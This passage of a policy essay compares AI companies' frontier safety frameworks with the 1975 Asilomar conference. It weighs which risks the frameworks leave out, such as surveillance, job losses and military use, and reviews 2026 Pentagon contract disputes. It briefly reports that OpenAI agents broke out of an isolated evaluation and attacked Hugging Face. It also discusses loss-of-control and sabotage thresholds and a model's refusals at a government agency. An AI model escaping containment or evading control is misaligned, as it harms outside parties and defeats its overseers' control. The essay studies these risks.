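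Anthropic made a similar choice. Its threshold for automated research names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as fields in which very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For now it tests only for AI research, partly because this work suits the models' present strengths and partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the rest. Anthropic adds that rapid progress in AI could bring on all the other dangers. That is a good argument for testing AI research first, but such tests don't show whether a model is about to transform weapons development.

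Other revisions have made the lists longer or more precise. Anthropic added a threshold for speeding up AI research in 2024 and one for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily in February 2026. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024, according to its *Frontier Safety*. The latest introduced a second kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains, according to an update to an earlier post (Google DeepMind 2025). Nearly all these changes concern weapons, hacking, manipulation or AI systems escaping human control.

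### How far the law adopts the list

GovAI writes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If so, legislators started from a list of dangers that the industry drew up itself, much as NIH started from the biologists' provisional statement.

The European rules for general-purpose models come with a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has written a specimen framework for an imaginary developer. METR based an early version mainly on the third draft of the code. The later one, METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), names four primary risks:

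- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

This is close to Google DeepMind's list. But METR's specimen also defines risk much more broadly, to include risks to fundamental rights and to society at large, and the imaginary developer has to look for dangers beyond the four. Someone worried about discrimination or surveillance could raise that concern there.

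California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly and leaves out manipulation. Its definition covers help with mass-casualty weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' or users' control.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both sets of rules. It lists the same four risks as METR's specimen. Its threshold for severity is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, which is far lower than the threshold in the company's own framework, where the dollar figure is at least a hundred times higher.

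OpenAI therefore brought the risk back, as manipulation, a little over a year after it had dropped persuasion. Its definition now includes election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. The other three risks have tiers that describe increasingly dangerous models, but manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks watching for misuse after release may work better than testing beforehand. It has not said how manipulative a model would have to be for OpenAI to hold it back. OpenAI (2026) says its older framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

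The law has made OpenAI address a subject it had left out and consider smaller disasters, but not different kinds of harm. Regulators could ask for that under the European definition.

### A pathogen and a ministry

Two cases show how the procedure sorts dangers. In the first, OpenAI's staff worry that someone with basic scientific training might use a model to produce a known biological weapon. To track a hazard closely, they must be satisfied that it meets five criteria:

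- There is a plausible route to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track that harm.
- The harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition.
- The danger is new, in that people could not have caused the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

The biological case meets all of them. The staff then set the threshold, which a model crosses if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what was available in 2021. Specialists write tests that cover the whole process in broad stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. They run these on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what it could do for somebody who got past its refusals. Outside experts may add laboratory studies. Before releasing a model that crosses the threshold, OpenAI has to protect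 it against theft and make it hard to misuse, for example by training it to refuse, monitoring how people use it, or limiting some functions to trusted users. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the remaining risk is small enough.

In the second case, an interior ministry wants a model to read millions of citizens' messages and pick out people who are likely to organise protests. The route to harm is plausible enough, and the danger is arguably new, since secret police have long read letters but could never read everyone's.

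The harm would be hard to measure. OpenAI could easily test whether a model can summarise messages and match names to opinions, but a company that sorts customer complaints needs the same skills. The score would therefore be a poor guide to the harm, which depends on who holds the messages, what the courts allow, and what happens to the people on the list. The case probably fails on severity too, because thousands of people might lose their jobs, go to prison, or stop saying what they think without anyone suffering a grave injury in the ordinary sense. The harm would also build up gradually, under laws that a later government could repeal.

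The staff therefore leave surveillance out at the first step, when they decide which scenarios to track. Nobody sets a threshold or designs a test for it, so no test result can trigger a safeguard against it.

Applying the remaining steps to this case would not help much. Every useful model would meet a threshold for reading and sorting text. Protection against theft would not matter, because the ministry is a paying customer. One safeguard OpenAI suggests is to give access only to people who will not use the model for severe harm, but a government department might well qualify as trustworthy.

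Anthropic's policy leads to a similar result more directly. It covers catastrophic risks, which Anthropic explains as existential threats or a "fundamental destabilization of global systems". One country's police would rarely pose a threat on that scale. A definition like METR's, however, could include mass surveillance as a threat to fundamental rights, so the obstacle is the companies' definitions rather than the idea of a framework. A developer might still turn the ministry away, but under its usage policy rather than its framework.

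### Safety that no model has by itself

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general objection in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that a model's safety depends largely on who uses it, for what, and in what surroundings. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, may produce the same text for honest marketing as for a fraud. The model has no information to distinguish the two, because the fraud depends on a link or attachment that the sender adds later. To prevent this by altering the model, a developer would have to stop it from writing good emails. Narayanan and Kapoor think the defence belongs elsewhere, such as in the software that screens incoming mail.

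OpenAI's treatment of manipulation supports this case. The company says influence campaigns are best handled by monitoring after release, which implies that the model alone is the wrong thing to test.

The argument is weaker for biological weapons. A model that knows no biology will not help a terrorist make them, wherever it is used, so a test that finds no dangerous knowledge is evidence of safety on that point. If a test does find such knowledge, the result is harder to interpret, because the danger then depends on safeguards, access to laboratories, and whether anyone wants to make a weapon.

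The companies also consider more than the model itself. OpenAI's safeguards include monitoring and access controls. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, meaning systems with aims their developers did not intend, depends partly on how much people rely on them and what they can access. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism therefore applies mainly to how companies decide that a danger exists. Once a company has decided, it looks well beyond the model for remedies. But it starts looking only after a capability has raised concern, and no capability would do so in the interior ministry case.

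### Jobs, power and discrimination

A second objection is that hazards people can test crowd out those they cannot. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, lists dangers that researchers have raised, including job losses from automation, bias in important decisions, the loss of social cohesion, biological weapons and threats to humanity's existence. Only the last two have an obvious place in all three frameworks.

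OpenAI's five criteria would exclude job losses only partly because they are hard to measure. If models put five million people who earned $50,000 each out of work, the lost wages would come to $250 billion a year, which might well meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the losses would arrive over several years, and governments could compensate people or help them find other work, so the harm would be neither immediate nor beyond remedy. It would also be hard to measure by testing the model, since employers decide whom to dismiss.

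Discrimination falls outside the framework for a different reason. It is among the easier hazards to test for, since a researcher can submit pairs of job applications that are identical except for the name and compare the model's scores. But a single unfair rejection is far less severe than the death of thousands, and the framework gives staff no way to add up small injuries to many people until they count as severe. OpenAI does study bias in its products, but not under the framework.

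Concentrated power fits the critics' account best. Examining a model cannot show whether one company or government will end up controlling the most capable systems. Anthropic comes closest to addressing this when it mentions the global balance of power, but even there it watches for a measurable sign, the pace of AI research.

The complaint that developers concentrate on risks they can measure is accurate for power and nuclear weapons, partly accurate for jobs, and inaccurate for discrimination. A preference for sudden, enormous disasters influences which risks they focus on as much as measurability does.

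"Crowding out" is also a stronger charge than "leaving out". To prove it, a critic would have to show that people testing for pathogens would otherwise be working on labour or discrimination, and a critic cannot show that from the frameworks. Anthropic says its other policies and its research on social effects address dangers outside its framework.

The best available survey of research gives the critics only limited support. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined whether AI safety research aims mainly to prevent human extinction, as people on both sides of the argument sometimes assume. They searched two large databases of academic papers in November 2023, added influential work the search had missed, and cut nearly 2,800 results to 383, which they sorted by the kind of risk each addressed.

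The largest of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight groups of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that go wrong when their data are messy or unusual. Other papers were about monitoring systems or defending them against inputs designed to fool them. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the question of whether an AI system would let people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than its reputation suggests and that it grew out of ordinary engineering. They fear that a public focus on extinction drives away researchers who care about safety but doubt the forecasts.

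This is good evidence that the field as a whole has not narrowed to catastrophes. It is weaker evidence about developers, because the review mostly left out unrefereed work, where companies publish much of their research. The review's eight risks extend beyond catastrophes, but most are still faults in a system, such as a classifier mistaking one thing for another, rather than concerns about who owns the system or who loses work because of it.

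The method partly explains that. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", so they would have missed a study of racial bias that mentioned only fairness. They also excluded papers about one narrow field of application, which might have ruled out a study of how one welfare office used an algorithm. Their review describes what researchers do under the name of safety, so it is not evidence that nobody studies the other subjects.

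### Companies that set their own examination

The documents support the third objection, that firms decide which risks they will answer for. At OpenAI an internal group approves the threat models, and the company's leaders can overrule its advice. At Anthropic the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting a separate trust that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

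Anthropic has used this power often. Anthropic (2026) records four versions between February and May 2026, and a fifth followed in July. The threshold for novel weapons shows how much the wording can matter. In February it concerned damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By July it concerned damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which is stricter. But the model now also had to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to give significant help to a team with expert backing. The company said it wanted to follow the real threat more closely, and this may be true. Anthropic publishes the versions, so anyone can compare them, but it needed no outsider's consent to change the threshold.

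Biologists also had a large say when NIH revised its levels after 1976, but there a government agency had the last word.

Anthropic more or less concedes the point. It says that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In the meantime it is experimenting with outside reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company and must publish their views. This is stricter than Asilomar, where most of the people voting on the rules worked under them. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and it looks for people with long experience testing models for dangerous capabilities. Such people are well placed to notice a poor test for biological weapons but less likely to ask why there is no test for something else, though they are free to do so.

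Blue and Hogan see this as the central fault of the Asilomar model, in which invited experts identify the risks of their own technology and propose rules before governments act. They think it lets developers shape both regulation and public opinion. They quote Taylor and Dewsbury, who describe the public's role in the Asilomar story as "one of dependence", because people wait for scientists to tell them what is at stake and when to worry. The frameworks could encourage the same dependence. When a company announces that a model has stayed below every threshold, readers may conclude that the model is safe, although the thresholds cover only the few dangers the company tests for.

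### Imagined weapons and weapons in use

Meredith Whittaker, who attended the 2017 Asilomar meeting, later made the objection closest to the historians' complaint about germ warfare. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Whittaker argue that discussion of AI and national security has focused too narrowly on whether models might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a danger they regard as hypothetical. Meanwhile, armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection, where mistakes can kill civilians. The three also point out that commercial models contain personal data that an enemy could exploit, and that building these models into military systems gives attackers new ways to compromise those systems. They propose keeping military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

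The frameworks support part of this argument. The companies mainly imagine novices, criminals and small groups misusing a model. Governments appear as thieves who might steal the weights or as partners to consult. Anthropic goes a little further at its highest threshold, where a developer would have to show that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, had become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. An air force that used a model to choose targets for an ordinary bombing campaign would not normally cross any of the thresholds, however many people it killed by mistake.

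It is harder to establish whether one subject has drawn attention away from the other. People can worry about both, and a company that stopped testing for biological weapons would not necessarily start examining air strikes. The charge that the weapons tests concern imaginary dangers still has some force for biological weapons, but much less for cyberattacks since OpenAI's announcement about Astra.

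### Who makes the comparison with 1975

Few of these critics base their case on the history of genetic engineering. Blue and Hogan compare AI with the 1975 conference, but they write about the 2017 principles and the letter that called for a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor reason from how software behaves in use, and Khlaaf, West and Whittaker from how armies use it. Vermeer discusses genetic engineering as a possible model for governing AI that is widely accessible but may pose great risks, not as a warning. Anthropic took the idea of graded containment from biology. The claim that frontier safety frameworks repeat the narrowing at Asilomar is therefore an inference from comparing these works with the historians', and it needs support from the documents.

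The closest match in AI developers' threat models is OpenAI's 2025 decision to rank nuclear weapons below biology, chemistry and hacking. Like the Asilomar organisers who left out the plasmid group's statement on military uses, OpenAI had a method that worked well on a different danger. But Berg and Baltimore removed weapons from the text altogether, whereas OpenAI kept nuclear weapons on a published list, gave its reasons, and promised to keep studying them.

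## The developers' reply and the record on military and social questions

OpenAI gave reasons for ranking nuclear weapons below biological ones. Developers also have more general reasons for building their frameworks around a few hazards. They can argue that the worst harms should come first, and that a threshold is useless unless somebody can measure whether a model has crossed it. They also say that other documents and teams deal with the rest. Independent researchers have made parts of this case better than the companies have. The claim about other documents is the easiest to check, because by November 2026 there was a long record of what companies did when a government wanted to use their models for war or surveillance.

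### Harms that nobody can undo

If a company releases a model that marks down job applicants with foreign names, people can discover the fault, compensate the applicants and correct the model. Nobody can undo a pandemic or a permanent loss of control over an AI system, so any useful precaution has to come first. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*. Most of the 25 worked at universities, though several had ties to AI companies. They think being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, and they point out that the world took decades to confront climate change.

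The organisers of Asilomar put off human genetics because its uses seemed remote and speculative. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, want governments and companies to prepare now because nobody knows when dangerous AI systems will arrive. They asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Their argument justifies a longer list of dangers than the frameworks contain. They count automated warfare, pervasive surveillance, and a few powerful actors using AI to make global inequality permanent among the large-scale risks. If a government used AI to make itself impossible to remove, that would be about as hard to reverse as a pandemic. Severity and permanence therefore don't explain why developers test whether their models can help with pathogens but not whether they can help a government entrench itself in this way.

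Bengio and colleagues also reject a choice between present and future harms. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) rejects it too, arguing that surveillance, job automation and military uses will become more disruptive as AI improves, so people worried about either present or future harms should care about them. The paper borrows an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, someone worried about biased policing and someone worried about rogue AI could both want outside auditors to have access to models, without agreeing on which danger is worse.

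Stix and Maas cite the 1975 conference as a case where a community came together and succeeded, and they mention its commitment to open public discussion. Historians who have listened to the tapes would object to that description. Stix and Maas also warn that early ways of framing a technology tend to become hard to change, which fits the historians' account of Asilomar rather well.

### Rules that need a measurement

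Bengio and colleagues asked companies to make "if-then" commitments, in which a developer names the safety measures it will take if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. This lets people who disagree about the future accept the same rule. Someone who expects AI to progress slowly loses little by agreeing to strict precautions for a model that can design a new pathogen, because they don't expect the precautions to apply for years. The rule works only if somebody can tell when the condition has been met. "If too much power is in too few hands" describes a reasonable worry, but a safety team could not tell when that had happened.

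This is close to the organisers' argument in 1975 that biohazards were the question biologists could answer. It is a good argument for having thresholds, but it gives less support for relying on them. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. They want researchers to learn to assess risk in its social setting as well, which they call an open problem. They also want governments to set the risk thresholds and developers to carry the burden of proof, whereas under the frameworks a company mostly sets its own thresholds.

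On weapons, developers have a straightforward answer to the comparison. Baltimore excluded deliberate misuse from the 1975 conference, but AI developers have put it at the centre of their threat models. Their frameworks focus on people who want to make biological weapons or break into computers, and mostly leave out lawful military customers.

Keeping AI systems contained is a real technical problem, not a comfortable subject that developers chose to avoid harder ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

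### Google's promise of 2018

The remaining claim is that other documents cover lawful customers. Companies have usage policies, which set out what people may do with a model, and they can add terms to individual contracts. If these policies and terms reliably restrained governments, the gap in the frameworks would hardly matter.

Google once made the clearest promise of this kind. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that after an outcry over Project Maven, a Department of Defense contract, Google let the contract lapse and published a set of AI principles in 2018. The company ruled out weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people (Data Center Dynamics) and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

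On 4 February 2025 Google dropped both commitments. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security". Google's post announcing the change, *Responsible AI*, presents it as part of the company's regular review of its policies. Google did not need anyone's consent to withdraw the promise, even if Hassabis and Manyika are right that democracies need well-equipped armies.

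In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a deal with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", for uses that included warfighting and intelligence, and all four deals provided for a two-way exchange of information. A usage policy suits a customer who buys a finished product and may misuse it, but these companies were helping the department develop the product.

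In April 2026 Google went further and signed a contract for classified work. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarises the terms from a report in The Information, which relied on an unnamed source. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters if the government asked. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks the phrase "is not intended for" has no legal weight, because such uses would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract.

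More than 600 employees asked Google to refuse classified work on the day it signed its AI contract with the Pentagon. They argued that Google's staff would not know what the military did with the models. A protest had ended a contract in 2018, but this one did not. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, he said senior managers had insisted the company would not sign.

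Two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, had left by late October. Kirsch called the company's oversight insufficient for military and classified settings. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that Liguori left over existing military contracts, not speculation about an AI apocalypse. Google says it checks such contracts against its usage policies and AI principles, as quoted from the BBC in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. These checks are less reassuring now that the principles no longer rule out weapons.

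Google also publishes a yearly report on responsible AI, which might have addressed these questions. The latest, Google (2026), concentrates on agentic risks, which come from AI systems that act by themselves, and frontier risks, which come from the most capable models. Google's framework already largely covers these subjects.

### OpenAI's red lines in contract language

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of Defense on classified work at the end of February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's secondary name for the department, lists three red lines. The department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" score.

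The contract language that OpenAI published is looser than the red line. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control". If an officer wanted the model to select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike, the red line would forbid it, but the contract clause would apply only if one of those rules required human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the department could not loosen the limits by rewriting its rules. In the published passage, however, only the directive on autonomous weapons carries a date.

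OpenAI relies on more than this clause. It runs the model in its own cloud and not on drones or other equipment in the field, because it believes a fully autonomous weapon would need the model to run on such equipment. It also keeps control of its safety software and has staff with security clearances working alongside the department. These precautions are better than Google's reported terms because they do not depend entirely on how the customer reads the law.

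Public criticism improved the surveillance terms of OpenAI's military contract within days. At first the contract prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

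The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that the department keeps to the terms. OpenAI says it can verify compliance itself and could end the contract after a breach, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of what happens on a classified network.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic's refusal to give up two limits on military use is a better test of limits outside the frameworks. The company was an enthusiastic military supplier. It says it was the first AI company to put frontier models on classified American networks, and by early 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. When the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. It had written them into its contracts and built safeguards for them into the models, according to Fortune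 (2026).

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argues that mass domestic surveillance should be off limits even where it is legal. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei therefore thought the law had fallen behind.

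He was less absolute about weapons. He called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said that fully autonomous ones, which select and attack targets with no human involved, might prove critical too. He objected that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He had offered to work with the department on this, but it had not accepted. No framework based on capability thresholds would have produced this limit, because those thresholds restrict models that have become too capable, whereas Anthropic was restricting a use for which its models were not capable enough.

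President Trump responded on 27 February by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he was having the company designated a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said the government had previously reserved for adversaries of the United States. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic sued over both.

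In one of Anthropic's two cases, a federal judge in California struck down a designation on 27 August as "unlawful retaliation" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In the other, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the law to cover suppliers that pose a risk without intending harm. The government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic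 had since fixed the refusals. The majority considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates.

The two sides disagree about how far Anthropic's limits went. Amodei said that the company had never objected to a particular military operation, but the court relied on evidence that Anthropic had told the department a possible operation would break its terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told CNBC that the terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic had said in an early March statement that the two exceptions were its only concerns.

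The dispute was still open in late November 2026. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, based on three earlier cases in which it reversed rulings for the executive. In the meantime, the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems. Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

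Developers can fairly cite this as evidence that a limit outside a framework may have real force, since Anthropic kept its exceptions even though it lost the Pentagon as a customer. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, and by 1 May it had agreed terms for classified use with xAI, Google and six other companies. The ruling may also make the next company more cautious. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former officials told the court that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

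The department also has a serious argument that in a democracy, elected governments rather than software companies decide how armies fight. Anthropic says it agrees. That makes it even more awkward that the two courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that objects, but were not asked to decide whether the government should buy Americans' data for mass surveillance or build fully autonomous weapons.

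### Where the European law stops

A legislature could settle these questions, but the most ambitious AI law, the EU AI Act, does not apply to AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company operates them. If a developer sells the same model to offices and to an army, the Act covers the sale to offices and the developer's general duties, but not the army's own use. Bengio and colleagues listed the exclusion of military uses among the weaknesses of early AI governance in general.

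The European legislators' reasons were that national security is the responsibility of the member states under the EU's treaties, and that they considered international law a better framework for the use of lethal force. Asilomar's defenders similarly argued that the Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with germ warfare. The biologists could point to a specific treaty, whereas autonomous weapons are subject to the general laws of war, and ministers were still calling for negotiations on a binding agreement about them in September 2026.

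### Jobs and power without a threshold

Developers do study how their models may affect employment. Since 2025 Anthropic has published an Economic Index, which sorts samples of people's conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved. OpenAI created a test called GDPval, in which experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations.

GDPval complicates the argument from measurability. It tests the model itself and produces a score that bears on whether employers could replace people. OpenAI could attach a threshold to that score now, but has not done so. No GDPval result obliges the company to delay a model, warn anyone or add a safeguard, whereas a result on a biological weapons test can.

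Such a threshold is open to sensible objections, but it need not stop a release. A high score does not show that employers will dismiss anyone, and most customers want a model that does useful work well. Delaying the model might only hand the business to a competitor, and governments are responsible for remedies for unemployment, such as benefits and retraining. A developer could instead promise to give labour ministries notice, perhaps six months, before releasing a model that matched professionals in most of an occupation's tasks. The research would then affect how the company releases models, without the company having to decide how many job losses a country can bear.

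The companies' rules go a little further on concentrated power. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but it gave no test for what counts as undue. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, published in January 2026, under which the model should never help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. This rule can affect how Claude responds when a would-be dictator asks for help, but it doesn't limit how much power Anthropic or its customers acquire lawfully.

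So the division of labour exists, but the teams have unequal power over a model's release. A team can delay the release if it finds the model dangerously good at biology, but those who find that it could replace accountants can only publish their results.

### A report and an accord

Two documents from 2026 show the same inequality outside the companies. More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second International AI Safety Report, which appeared in February. It has sections on the labour market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own choices, as well as covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which had separate sections on bias, privacy and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, including on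 jobs.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more powerful signatories but covers less. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, four days after the appeals court upheld the designation of Anthropic, one of the six. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures concern how a company supervises itself. They don't settle what an army may do with a model or what happens to people whose work it takes over. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

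An auditor with the right clearances might still be able to find out whether OpenAI's red lines hold on a classified network, which outsiders can only guess at. Whether auditors under the accord will look there depends on what the companies ask them to examine.

### Ignored, studied or settled

When critics complain that developers neglect a subject, they may mean that nobody is looking at it, that people study it and nothing follows, or that it has reached the wrong institution. The record differs from one question to the next:

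| Question | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a model help a novice make a known biological weapon? | Developers test for this and can hold back the model |
| Should armies use current models in fully autonomous weapons? | Suppliers and the Pentagon dispute it in contracts, and no legislature or treaty has settled it |
| May American agencies use AI to track people with data they have bought? | OpenAI's contract forbids deliberate tracking, but the wider law is unsettled |
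| May they do the same to foreigners on a large scale? | The companies' red lines leave it out |
| How many jobs will models replace? | Developers and academics study it, with no automatic consequence |
| Who should control the most capable systems? | Companies mention it as a concern and hardly measure it |
| May an employer use AI to judge a video interview? | Illinois has settled it by law, with conditions |

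Surveillance of foreigners is the clearest case of a subject that the developers' stated limits no longer cover. Google's 2018 pledge referred to international norms, which protect people everywhere. The limits that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic defended in 2026 concerned domestic surveillance, although most users of their models are not American. Amodei expressly supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

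The Illinois law is a modest counterexample to the idea that social questions are too vague to regulate. It requires employers to tell applicants about the AI, explain how it works and get their consent. Stix and Maas list it among measures that followed well-publicised failures of algorithms. Legislators did not need a capability threshold because they regulated what employers do rather than the model.

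### Suppliers, customers and the missing NIH

Some of the contrast with 1975 arises because the people involved were in different positions. Recombinant DNA was a research method that hardly anyone outside universities could use, so a pause inconvenienced a few laboratories. Anthropic's models, however, were in military use well before the argument about them became public. CNBC reported that the Pentagon relied on them in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, and Trump's order allowed up to six months to phase them out. Whether to permit a use is much harder to discuss calmly when soldiers already depend on it.

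The developers are also private firms with investors to satisfy. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and the company claims that its exclusion by the Pentagon has cost it billions in lost business. A biologist who accepted a restriction in 1975 risked losing a race to publish, whereas a company that accepts one has to explain it to shareholders. The publicity can help the company, though, as when Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order.

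Models are also harder to inspect than laboratories. Vermeer concludes from nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering that governments control physical things much more easily than information. A model is a file, and once a copy is running on an isolated military network, the company that made it may be unable to see how people use it. The chips that run models are physical, but controlling who has them does not reveal how a lawful owner uses them.

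The largest difference is that AI developers don't depend on a single funder. In the 1970s NIH paid for so much American biology that its conditions reached nearly everyone in the field. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, while the company's annualized revenue exceeded $47 billion by May 2026. Even if paid in a single year, the contract would have been less than half of one per cent of that revenue. Anthropic could afford to refuse the terms, which is partly why the government turned to a designation that could also affect the company's business with other contractors.

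This independence let a company keep two safeguards against the wishes of its government, but it would also let a less scrupulous company ignore a government that wanted more safeguards. In 1976 NIH used its money to make scientists accept restrictions, while fifty years later the Department of Defense used its contracts to press a developer to remove restrictions.
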